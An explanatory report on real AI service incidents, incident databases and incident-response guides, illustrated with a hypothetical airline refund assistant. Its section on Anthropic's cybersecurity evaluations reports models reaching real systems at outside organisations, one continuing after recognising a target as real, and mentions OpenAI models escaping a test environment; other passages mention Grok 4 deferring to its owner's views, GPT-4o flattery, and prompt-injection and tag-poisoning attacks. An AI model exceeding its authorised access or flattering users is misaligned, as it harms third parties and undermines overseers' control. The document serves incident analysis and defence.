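Alerts reached the engineers at 3:13, and by 3:16 they knew the cause. But they needed the control planes to remove the software, and the control planes were too overloaded to accept commands. The engineers made clusters smaller, blocked new requests to the control planes and increased the control planes' capacity, working on all three in parallel. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38.

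A staged release would have limited this failure if it had started with a large cluster and then paused for longer than the cached addresses lasted. With a half-hour pause, only that cluster would have failed. OpenAI monitored its services during the rollout but did not sufficiently monitor the clusters they ran on. It promised to monitor both in future, to release infrastructure settings in stages, and to build a way to reach the control planes in an emergency.

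Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) treats the outage as further evidence for the conjecture that reliable systems often fail because of a part meant to make them more reliable. Cloudflare's permission change also fits, since it was part of an effort to make database queries more secure and reliable. A company that releases changes cautiously only when they look dangerous would probably have released both of these without that caution.

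### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Both of those outages were obvious to users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the dates and effects of three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 while the service kept running.

| Fault | Start | Requests affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | New routing logic from 4 September |
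| A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted output | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 2 September |
| New code triggered a fault in the compiler for those chips | 25 or 26 August | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, and possibly to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

The routing fault affected few requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share of misrouted requests peaked two days later. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers for a whole conversation while others noticed nothing.

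About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period sent at least one message that went to the wrong type of server. A small share of misrouted requests could affect this many people. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about 30% of people who sent 45 messages would have at least one go to the wrong server (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). Companies that bought Claude through a cloud service were much less affected. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

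The wrong server setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The fault in the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a chip, was harder to find. When Claude writes, its software calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one at random from the more likely ones. Some steps used more precise arithmetic than others, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes dropped that token.

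Anthropic had added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025, its engineers corrected the difference in precision and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, and switching on debugging tools could change whether it did. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact but slightly less efficient calculation.

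Anthropic normally tries a change on a small group first, but that helps only if the measurements reveal the fault. Its evaluations did not detect this one, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. A fault this small would also have been hard to see in overall accuracy. If misrouting reduced accuracy by 20 percentage points on 0.8% of requests, the overall figure would fall by only 0.16 points.

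Checking the route itself would have been easier. A program could compare the length of each request with the type of server that received it and raise an alarm when they did not match, without judging the answers. Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, which should also help. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, which would probably have caught the corrupted output but not the misrouting.

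Deployers could not easily tell when the incident was over. Anthropic wrote on 12 September, in its public status report *Model output quality* (2025), that it saw no ongoing issues. According to its postmortem, the routing correction was complete by 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and Google's, and by 18 September on Amazon's.

### An unreviewed change to Grok's prompt

A system prompt is ordinary text, so one person with access to it can change a whole service in a minute. At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, according to the company's account in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). Grok began to make claims about violence against white people in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and the problem ended after a few hours, according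 to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

xAI called the edit unauthorised and said that it had circumvented the company's review process. It did not disclose who made the edit or how that person got around the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. The repetition suggests that staff could still change the live prompt without anyone else's approval. Because the May edit lacked authority, it fits the US statutory definition of an incident better than most control-plane errors do.

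In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI promised additional checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. It also promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Two-person approval would have stopped the May edit only if the live service had no other way to receive a new prompt. The prompt published on GitHub may also differ from the one in use. A company can address both problems by regularly comparing the running prompt with the approved one and raising an alarm if they differ.

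In July 2025, xAI explained that when users asked its new model, Grok 4, what it thought about a topic, the model searched for what xAI or Musk might have said and aligned its answer with that. xAI edited the prompt to correct this, and Willison (2025) could link to the exact change because the record was public. Two-person approval of prompts would not have prevented the problem, because it came from how the model used web search, not from an unapproved edit. The correction was itself a prompt change for the whole service, so it could have had side effects like those of the shortened prompt in Claude Code.

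### A test network with an open path to the internet

Tool permissions and network boundaries limit the harm a component can do when something else goes wrong, but they fail if the people responsible are mistaken about where the boundary is. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that three of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations during tests of the models' cybersecurity skills.

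Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped with the tests. The models at first treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not look for them until July, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and entered systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but was still trying to reach one of the organisations when it published its account on 30 July. The other two had not noticed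 the activity themselves. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records that Anthropic also temporarily halted AI training and tightened its security.

The review covered 141,006 test runs, of which only six were involved in the incidents. Spot checks of the records would probably have missed them, because a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

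Testing the boundary would have been much more reliable, because the open path existed whether or not a model used it. Before each evaluation, a program on the test machine could try to contact an outside address that the company controls, and cancel the evaluation if it gets a reply. Anthropic lists live monitoring, a more thorough review of the logs and careful checks of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

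Anthropic also thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have helped. But instructions are a weaker safeguard than a closed network. One model stopped after identifying a target as real, while another continued even after doing so.

The airline can test its own boundaries in the same way. It could use the drafting model's credentials to request an unrelated passenger's booking, or try to send a payment from the test copy of its assistant. Both attempts should fail. Ordinary software tests mostly check that permitted actions work, so a component with too many permissions will pass them.

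### How common these faults are

The available counts cover problems related to control-plane errors rather than those errors themselves. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 705 failures reported by people who adapt and run open-source models themselves. Paul and Nandy cite the study's finding that environment and infrastructure faults caused 45.7% of the failures, or about 322. Yu and colleagues conclude that users struggle mainly with deployment and configuration, and less with flaws in the models.

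A company that calls a model through an API leaves much of that work to its provider, so the 45.7% does not apply directly to a service like the airline's. Like other counts of reported failures, the figure leaves out faults that nobody noticed.

Vardhan claims that most AI failures in real use originate outside the model, but gives no counts. Model configuration caused 16% of the serious incidents on Microsoft's platform. In Paul and Nandy's collection, 4% of incidents involved a component gaining wider permissions through a tool. The two studies define their categories too differently for anyone to combine the figures into one estimate.

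### Choosing checks for a change

No single check would have stopped all these incidents.

| Incident | Check most likely to have worked | What the check needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's feature file | Validation of the generated file | A limit on the number of features, applied before publication |
| OpenAI's telemetry | Staged configuration release | A large cluster in an early stage and a pause of about half an hour |
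| Anthropic's misrouting | Automatic comparison of request and server type | A record of where each request went |
| Anthropic's corrupted output | Test for unexpected characters | Enough sample answers from the servers with the new setting |
| Anthropic's compiler fault | Comparison with an exact calculation | Tests under the same conditions as live traffic |
| Grok's prompt in May 2025 | Two-person approval | No way to change the live prompt without it |
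| Anthropic's evaluations | Test of the network boundary | A connection attempt from the same machine the model uses |

Validation usually takes the least effort of these checks. The airline could reject any refund limit above $1,000, or any routing rule that names a model it doesn't use. But a limit of $900 would pass even if the engineer had meant to type $90. A second person might catch that if she had written what she intended in the change request. Review is less useful when the harm depends on facts that aren't in the text. Someone who read OpenAI's configuration might have found it reasonable if they didn't know how the load it created would grow on a large cluster.

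Staged release can catch errors that no program checks for and no reviewer anticipates, but it needs enough traffic. If the airline sends 1% of requests through a new setting for an hour, about eight requests will use it. That would be enough to reveal a crash, but not a rise in wrong decisions from 1% to 3%. Even after a full day and 200 requests, the airline would expect six wrong decisions instead of two, and somebody would have to check the letters to find them. To catch subtle errors, the airline would do better to run the new setting on stored requests with known answers first.

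The airline must also decide what happens when a setting fails its check. Cloudflare's first choice is to keep using the last good version, which it calls failing stale. If there isn't one, its systems either "fail open" and let traffic through with reduced protection, or "fail closed" and block it. Letting visitors into a website without a bot score is usually better than an outage. But if the refund assistant can't read its payment limit, it should pay no refund until a person approves it. An old version can also cause harm if it is out of date, as last year's fare rules would be, so the airline's index needs an expiry date as well as a backup.

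Urgent changes are the hardest to check, because waiting is also risky. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began when it changed a security tool to protect customers from a new software vulnerability. It applied the change everywhere at once, and 28% of the applications behind its network failed for about 25 minutes. Even in an emergency, the airline could validate a new setting automatically and try it on a small share of traffic for a few minutes. This could stop a change that breaks every request, though it would not reveal a subtle error.

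## What AI incident databases record and what they leave out

The best-known public collections of AI incidents usually start from a news story, whereas status pages and bug trackers also log faults that the press never covered. An airline can use the incident collections to learn what kinds of harm AI has caused, but it will learn much less about how often a document index goes out of date, because most such faults never reach the news and the records rarely include enough detail to identify one.

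### The main collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive maintained by volunteers and staff of the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a case, and editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. In March 2026, the database held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). By the end of July, its incident numbers had reached 1618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

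The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects incidents from news media worldwide in near real time. The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also accepts public submissions. It listed 1,009 incidents and 411 broader "issues" in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025).

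The incident tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gathers no cases of its own. It uses a language model to read and label reports from the AI Incident Database (AIID), according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base run by the US non-profit MITRE, describes how attackers target AI systems. MITRE also runs a scheme for organisations to share anonymised incident reports. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study that found 89 real attack scenarios in ATLAS and the AIID combined.

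Each database defines an incident differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions used by the AIID, the OECD and AIAAIC.

| Collection | What it counts |
|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system |
| OECD monitor | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment that follows from developing, using or a malfunction of AI; it also collects hazards |
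| AIAAIC | Sudden disruptions, losses, emergencies and crises that have come to public notice and did harm or could have done |
| MIT tracker | Whatever the AIID has accepted |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems and the techniques behind them |

How a database defines an incident affects how many it counts. Agarwal and Nene object to AIAAIC listing smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre, because no AI application caused it. The case might qualify under the OECD's definition, which covers environmental harm that AI development indirectly leads to.

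Suppose the airline's engineer had noticed the bad index rebuild within ten minutes and reversed it before any refund went out. The AIID could accept the event as a near harm, but AIAAIC could not because it never became public. The editors of either database would learn of it only if someone at the airline reported it.

### Classifying by cause and by harm

Some labelling schemes describe why an incident happened and others describe the damage. The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy describes causes. An analyst records the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that made it fail, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". MIT's causal taxonomy is coarser, recording whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the event happened before or after deployment.

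The harm framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that might occur. MIT's domain taxonomy sorts cases into seven broad areas of risk with 24 subdivisions.

An Air Canada case shows the difference. The airline had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) puts the refund at US$482, plus legal costs, and reports that the airline then suspended the chatbot. The labels below are one reasonable reading of those facts, not an official coding.

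| Scheme | Label for the Air Canada case |
|---|---|
| GMF (cause) | Goal: answer customers' questions (known). Method: language model (potential). Failure: invented or outdated answer (potential) |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| CSET framework (harm) | Tangible harm that occurred: financial loss |
| MIT domains (harm) | Misinformation, or AI failures and limitations |

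The financial loss is easy to code and would be the same whatever went wrong inside the chatbot. An engineer would need the GMF failure label, but that label is a guess, because four explanations fit the public account. The chatbot might have used an old policy page, a new model version might have started to produce unsupported answers, a supplier might have changed a component, or someone might have written a bad instruction into the prompt.

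To choose between them, an investigator would need three things that the record has no place for:

- **Version:** which model, prompt and document index produced the answer, and when each last changed.
- **Dependency:** which outside models, tools and services the chatbot relied on.
- **Propagation path:** where the false policy entered, and which components passed it on.

Agarwal and Nene found no field for application version, cause or severity in either the AIID or AIAAIC. The AIID's core fields cover the title, description, date, alleged deployer, harmed parties and the AI system involved. Analysts can add a cause through GMF, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries contain only the core fields. MIT's language model can label far more cases than human volunteers, but it uses the same reports, so it can't recover a version number that journalists didn't include.

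### What analysts found in the records

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that In-Q-Tel examined 169 publicly reported incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% were unintentional, meaning that no attacker was involved. Later collections show a much larger share of intentional incidents. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classed 51% of incidents as intentional. Among the cases with MIT intent labels in the AI Incident Database, 42% were intentional (416 intentional, 560 unintentional and 12 other).

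Ordinary malfunctions have not necessarily become rarer. Image and voice generators have made fraud and fake videos cheap, and these now fill much of the database. The AIID added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, and Atherton placed 64 of them under scams, political influence or synthetic sexual images. The definitions also differ. In-Q-Tel's current definition requires "undesirable or unexpected behavior" by an AI system, and a fake-video generator that does what a fraudster asks is behaving as expected. The airline shouldn't use the 95% or the 51% figure to predict how many of its own incidents will involve an attacker.

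*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) maps more than 1,200 incidents to 29 groups of technical vulnerability, which are divided into over 120 finer types. It lists the AIID, the MIT tracker and AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, as its sources. Nearly all the evidence probably comes from the AIID, because the tracker relabels AIID cases and Krawczyk and colleagues counted only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports in AVID.

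The groups range from input integrity and model behaviour to compliance and harms after deployment, so the list mixes causes with consequences. It could still help a deployer check its risk register for gaps. CORTEX also scores each vulnerability, starting with likelihood multiplied by impact. A deployer that took the likelihood from AIID counts would rank fake-video fraud far above a stale index, even if it ran a refund assistant that fraudsters had never targeted.

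Popchanovska and colleagues studied what organisations did after an incident. They combined 9,705 news articles from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor and used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract every response that an article mentioned. The model found at least one response in 6,893 articles (71%). They sorted the responses into 32 subcategories, 23 from an existing MIT taxonomy and nine new ones.

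About 40% of the 23,994 labels fell into the new subcategories, which include switching off features, court action, compensation and denying responsibility. MIT had built its taxonomy from 13 published frameworks, so such frameworks appear to have left out much of what organisations do once an incident is public. Popchanovska and colleagues call this a 67% expansion, which is the ratio of labels in the new subcategories to labels in the old ones. The number of subcategories grew by 39%.

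The study counted articles, so a lawsuit covered by twenty newspapers could count twenty times. It did not measure whether any response reduced harm, although its title is about what works. Organisations in the remaining 29% of articles may still have responded, because a company that restores an index or returns to an older model has little reason to tell the press. The study therefore mostly covers visible responses. For example, after reports of disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, YouTube apologised, removed more than 50 channels and set age limits on some content.

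### How the source shapes the sample

If failures of kind *i* happen *nᵢ* times and a share *rᵢ* of them reaches a database, that kind makes up *nᵢrᵢ* / Σ*nⱼrⱼ* of the records. Suppose deployers had 900 silent update regressions and 100 obvious outages in a year, and the database recorded 1% of the regressions and 50% of the outages. It would hold 9 regressions and 50 outages, so regressions would make up about 15% of the records but 90% of the failures. Nobody knows the real values of *r*, so nobody can calculate from the records how common each kind of failure is.

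The number of incidents recorded also depends on where editors look. At least 15 of the AIID's 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that he searched local coverage and worked backwards after seeing reports of manipulated media around an election. He warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. The database had added 109 incidents in the previous three months, many of which Atherton attributed to searches of news outside the English-speaking world. The increase from 109 to 148 may therefore be due to more searching rather than more harm.

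Developers could fill some of the gaps but seldom do. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found that the companies that develop AI and the people who use it report too little.

Engineers use company postmortems and issue trackers to record faults that outsiders would never notice, including some that they fixed before anyone was harmed. Paul and Nandy drew 150 incidents from such sources, and about half were silent. But these records come from organisations that investigate their faults and share the results, and they often contain little about the people affected. Anthropic's account of its 2025 routing fault gives the share of misrouted requests, but not how the poor answers affected people.

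Near misses are especially hard to find. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries collect them systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for this. If the airline's test questions reveal a bad index and an engineer repairs it before launch, the only trace may be a closed ticket. Another airline could later make the same mistake and have no test that catches it.

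### What the counts can support

A well-documented entry shows that a kind of failure can happen and describes the harm that followed. If analysts remove duplicates and check the allegations, the number of remaining entries is a minimum count of incidents. They can't calculate an incident rate from these databases alone, because none records a denominator, such as the number of services in operation or requests handled.

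Provider outages, one form of service-chain breakage, come closest to having a measurable rate, because status pages log them over a known period. Rates for renamed data fields and withdrawn models are harder to estimate because these changes may leave no public trace.

Experiments are more informative than databases about update regressions. Xu and Wu put the same test questions to the old and new versions of a model, so they could measure how many the new version answered worse. Their percentages don't show how often deployers release an update that harms users. The press noticed GPT-4o's flattery because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, but it would probably miss a rise in wrong refunds at one airline.

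There is no usable overall count of control-plane misconfigurations. The figure for model configuration on Microsoft's platform is only a share of one company's serious incidents. Press coverage depends heavily on what the mistake produces. Grok's altered prompt made the news within hours because it led to offensive replies, but an engineer's mistyped refund limit would not make the news.

Analysts can count cascading model failures only if the record shows how the error spread from one model to another. The share of growing errors that Paul and Nandy found describes only the cases they collected, so it can't be generalized to all chained services.

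Even with perfect reporting, people would have to agree on what to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm spread across separate deployments of one model. If a provider's bad update raises the error rate at 1,000 companies, a database could reasonably record one incident or 1,000, and the choice would change how common such failures appear.

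### Two proposals for better records

Agarwal and Nene's 2025 schema lists 30 fields for recording incidents in critical digital infrastructure, such as telecoms and energy. It adds application version, cause and severity (from low to critical) to what the AIID and AIAAIC already collect. The accompanying taxonomy has four causes: AI misconfiguration, failure to predict needed maintenance, security vulnerability and human error. A wrong routing rule fits easily under misconfiguration, but a provider's outage or a worse model version doesn't clearly fit any of the four.

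In July 2026 Sidhu and colleagues proposed a reporting template that suits chained services better, because the reporter fills in a separate entry for each system that may have contributed.

| Missing information | 2025 schema | July 2026 template |
|---|---|---|
| Version | One field for the application | Model name and version for each system |
| Dependency | No field | Description of connected tools and APIs |
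| Propagation path | No field | Main and other contributing systems, with a description of how they interacted |
| Cause | Field with four categories | List including data, model, system, deployment and external factors |
| Severity | Four levels | People affected and economic damage, but no overall level |

The template also lets reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and add detail in later reports, so an airline could file a first report before finding the cause.

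Neither proposal would fully capture the bad index rebuild. The airline's drafting model had not changed, so its version number would be correct but unhelpful. The reporter would have to mention the new index in a free-text field, where a later search might miss it. The template also defines the end date as when the system returns to normal. For the airline, that would be when it restored this year's fare rules, although it might still owe money to passengers it had wrongly refused.

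Reporters could include the propagation path in the template's description of how systems interacted, but each would write it differently. An ordered list would be easier to compare. The airline's list would name the index, the drafting model, the checking model and the payment tool, in that order, with the version of each and whether it accepted the old rule. Mandatory reporting mostly covers serious harm, so the airline would probably keep this list for its own use.

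## What published guides to AI incident response prescribe

An airline writing its own plan for a bad index rebuild can start from several published guides to AI incident response. Most come from computer security, and they cover attacks in much more detail than faulty updates or supplier outages.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) has the most procedures of the guides described here. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS, and is meant to limit the damage when attackers exploit an AI system. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, offers a way of thinking about the problem and leaves detailed procedures for later publications. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) is for security staff who may know little about generative AI. In-Q-Tel and Microsoft have published shorter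 advice.

### What starts a response

OWASP defines an incident most broadly, as any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to "unintended, harmful, or risk-elevating outcomes", so the airline's wrong refunds qualify even though no attacker was involved. In-Q-Tel's definition, which Brennen presents, includes potential harm, so it would also cover a bad index that an engineer caught before any refund went out.

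Under the AI Safety Institute's definition, an AI incident occurs when a system unexpectedly departs from ethical norms or safety standards by more than an organisation or society will accept. The airline would have to set that limit in advance, perhaps by accepting 200 wrong decisions a day but not 600. An outage at the model provider doesn't fit any of the three definitions well, because they concern how an AI system behaves and a model that is down produces no output.

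The Coalition for Secure AI's guide is inconsistent on this point. Its summary lists falling accuracy and nonsensical answers among AI incidents, but under its triage instructions, staff must confirm that they have a security incident and then classify it by attack category. Only two or three of the 20 types they must choose from can happen without an attacker. One example is an agent that closes the curtains when somebody says "thanks". The nearest entries for a bad index are data poisoning, which the coalition defines as deliberate, and tampering with a system's inputs.

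Microsoft warned in an April 2026 post that when no category fits an incident, staff file it under "other" and lose information that would have helped them. The airline could avoid this by adding its own categories for bad updates, supplier failures and wrong settings.

### What evidence to keep

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording twelve attributes of an AI system's activity, including the time, the prompt, the answer, the model's version, the documents the system fetched, the tools it called and an identifier that links records from different services. After the bad rebuild, the record of fetched documents would show last year's rule, and an engineer could use the identifier to trace that rule from the index to the payment. These records would supply most of the version and path information missing from public incident databases.

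The twelve attributes don't include the version of the index, although the coalition's advice to keep versions of configurations could cover it. Without that version, the airline's engineers would have to work out from the text of each rule when the change took effect. The coalition also wants companies to keep the model's raw answers, because the same prompt may not produce the same answer again.

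The AI Safety Institute emphasizes dependencies more. It calls for a record of a system's models, training data, outside services and software libraries, updated whenever one of them changes. This resembles an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of such dependencies. The institute notes that such a list doesn't show how the system behaves while it runs, so investigators also need activity logs. At the airline, the list would show that the drafting and checking models both use the document index, and the logs would show which refunds relied on the old rule.

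Keeping records for an investigation can conflict with privacy. Microsoft notes that many AI systems log little and delete the logs quickly to protect users, which leaves investigators with less to examine. It advises companies to settle this trade-off before an incident.

The guides also differ on whether to collect evidence or stop the harm first. The coalition wants forensic copies made before containment, while Microsoft wants to stop the harm immediately and investigate in parallel. If the airline spent half an hour copying data before stopping the assistant, the assistant would handle about 420 more requests in the meantime. The airline could avoid most of this delay by routinely storing every index build and logging every decision. Copying first makes more sense when containment destroys evidence. For example, the coalition suggests resetting the memory of an assistant that remembers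 past conversations, which could erase the only trace of what went wrong.

### One playbook, step by step

The coalition's framework includes six sample playbooks, which are written procedures for particular incidents. They are based on CACAO, an OASIS format that software can read, so a program can carry out some steps and pass others to a person.

One playbook deals with Poison-RAG, an attack on systems that recommend products or other items. These systems use descriptive tags to decide which items match a request. The attacker edits the tags to push an item up or down the results, without needing access to the model. The playbook has seven steps:

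1. A detector inspects new tags for suspicious meanings and for changes that would strongly affect how often people see an item.
2. If it finds nothing suspicious, the procedure ends.
3. If it finds something, the system temporarily removes the item from the search index.
4. The team responsible for the tags receives an alert with the suspicious tags and their scores.
5. A person approves, corrects or deletes the tags.
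6. The system recalculates the vectors of the approved items and refreshes the index.
7. The system logs the incident.

This is a sensible response to a few bad tags. Users can still search for everything else, and the item stays out of the index until a person has checked it.

The first step would not detect the airline's rebuild, because last year's fare rules are genuine documents with ordinary wording and nobody submitted a suspicious tag. Even if an engineer started the procedure by hand, refreshing the index could bring the old rules back, because no step compares the documents with the current source.

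The playbook also goes straight from refreshing the index to logging the incident, without the tests that the framework's main text calls for before a repaired system returns to use. It has no step for finding people who received bad results before the detector raised the alarm. For the airline, these would be all the passengers whom the assistant had wrongly paid or refused.

A company couldn't run this playbook as written. It names a "Tag Anomaly Detector" but gives no command for starting one. It also uses a playbook type and a kind of decision step that aren't on the framework's own lists of what CACAO allows. Four of the other five samples do the same, so software that enforced those lists would reject five of the six.

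### Observing a system and controlling it

The AI Safety Institute judges a company's readiness by its observability and controllability. Observability is how well staff can monitor, in real time, the basis for a system's decisions, its internal state and its data flow. Controllability is how well they can limit the effects of the system's behaviour. The institute links observability to detection and analysis, and controllability to containment and recovery. The two abilities give four combinations, illustrated here with the airline.

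| Staff can observe | Staff can control | Institute's description | Example at the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Ideal | Engineers trace the wrong refunds to the rebuild and restore the current index |
| Yes | No | Limited control | They trace the errors to the provider's new model but have no other model to use |
| No | Yes | Limited observation | They can't find the faulty component, so they switch off the whole assistant |
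| No | No | Unmanaged | They can neither find the cause nor stop the payments |

A company may be in different rows for different components. The airline, for instance, can inspect and restore its own index but can see little of what happens inside the drafting model.

The case for containing the smallest possible unit follows from the third row. Conventional responders isolate a server, a network or an account, which works well when they know what each one does. In an AI system, models, data and outside services are so closely connected that isolating a server may stop too much or too little. The institute gives the example of a document collection that accidentally contains personal information. If staff can't isolate the file, they may have to shut down the whole service. The institute would rather staff remove one data source, disconnect one outside service or switch to another model,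 and keep the rest running.

Suppose the airline finds that only the rules for tickets that combine several airlines are wrong. It could send the 2,000 daily requests about those tickets to staff and let the assistant continue with the other 18,000.

But responders can choose the smallest unit safely only once they know how far the fault extends. The rebuild brought back all of last year's rules. If the airline removed only the rule that a passenger had complained about, the others would keep causing wrong refunds. Brennen warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. In-Q-Tel therefore recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it launches, stating what to do with the system while the cause is being investigated. The airline could combine the two ideas by holding all payments at first, then reopening the parts of the service it has shown to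 be sound.

The institute also proposes an "incident judge", an AI that would infer the cause of an incident, estimate how far it had spread and choose the smallest effective containment. Other software would then carry out the decision. The judge would learn from each incident to respond faster.

This is a proposal, and the three scenarios that illustrate its benefits are hypothetical. Two involve attacks through hidden instructions: a planning agent ships goods without authorisation, and a call-centre assistant tells every customer that returns are free.

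In the remaining scenario, a company makes an ordinary update, adapting another firm's model for a customer with mislabelled data, and the customer's system starts making bad business decisions. Without the institute's measures, the model's developer says its product is sound, the company that adapted it has no training logs, and nobody finds the cause. With the measures in place, an AI finds the mislabelled data in the logs, and the system isolates the affected parts and restores the model before a person intervenes.

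The story shows why training records matter, but it isn't evidence that an AI could make such a diagnosis reliably. A judge that relied on the airline's document index would repeat the checking model's mistake. The judge could also misdiagnose a fault and switch off a healthy component, which could cause an outage.

The institute proposes a register of containment measures, prepared in advance and linked to the system's components. The register doesn't depend on the judge, and the airline could write it by hand, listing for each component how to switch it off, who may do so and what takes over.

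### Who decides

The Coalition for Secure AI sets out responsibilities in a sample table. An incident commander has final authority to declare an incident and take a model offline. Engineers do the technical work. The legal department is consulted before a model goes offline and has the final say on public statements.

OWASP instead gives one of these decisions, whether to restore an earlier model or use a kill switch, to its model governance lead, who also checks documentation and versions. An airline that copied both guides could end up with two people who each believed the decision was theirs. Microsoft prefers a single commander, who doesn't need to be the best technical expert. It also says staff should feel safe raising an alarm early, because an unnecessary alarm usually does much less harm than a late one.

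In-Q-Tel leaves the answers to each organisation but lists nine topics that a response policy should cover. Four are about people: who takes part, who makes decisions, who is accountable for the response and who revises the policy later. The other five are:

- how to triage an incident
- how to reproduce and verify it
- when to keep watching and when to intervene
- how to preserve systems and data as evidence
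- how to communicate during and after the incident

Delaying intervention to watch an incident can be more useful in an attack than in a malfunction. A security team may watch an intruder for a while before stepping in, to learn what he wants. The airline would gain much less by letting its assistant keep paying wrong refunds, because its engineers could study the same fault on stored requests.

Saul, in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, argues that teams should make decisions like these before an incident. He reports that the Amazon Web Services customers who respond fastest have prepared in three areas: the accounts and keys that software uses, the data they collect, and decisions about containment. They don't have more tools or bigger teams. His evidence is his team's casework rather than a controlled comparison.

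The airline cannot gain control over the provider's model by assigning roles internally. The coalition makes providers responsible for the model's robustness and the systems that run it, and deployers responsible for their prompts, filters and incident detection. It wants contracts to state who does what during an incident. Under this division, the airline would have to detect a bad model update, but only the provider could repair the model.

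### Which failures the guides cover

The table shows each guide's most relevant material on the four kinds of failure. Monitoring advice that mentions a failure counts as partial coverage, because it may help staff find a fault without telling them how to respond.

| Guide | Cascading model failure | Update regression | Service-chain breakage | Control-plane misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
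| Coalition for Secure AI | Partial: an identifier links records across services | Partial: accuracy monitoring and return to an earlier model, but no sample playbook | Thin: supplier contracts, vendor alerts and alternative systems | Partial: versions of prompts and settings; the case study is a firewall error that an attacker exploited |
| AI Safety Institute | Good in principle: trace how a fault spreads and isolate its source | One hypothetical scenario, about mislabelled training data | Partial: disconnect or replace an outside service | Thin: records of the system's configuration |
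| OWASP | Good: counts affected decisions and other AI systems that use the output | Partial: monitors accuracy and unscheduled retraining | Chapters on attacks against supply chains and model providers | Partial: treats unexpected pipeline changes as signs of compromise |
| Brennen | General containment plan only | Names data drift as a cause, plus the general plan | General containment plan only | General containment plan only |
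| Microsoft | Partial: several causes may interact | Partial: names odd behaviour after an update as a warning sign | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

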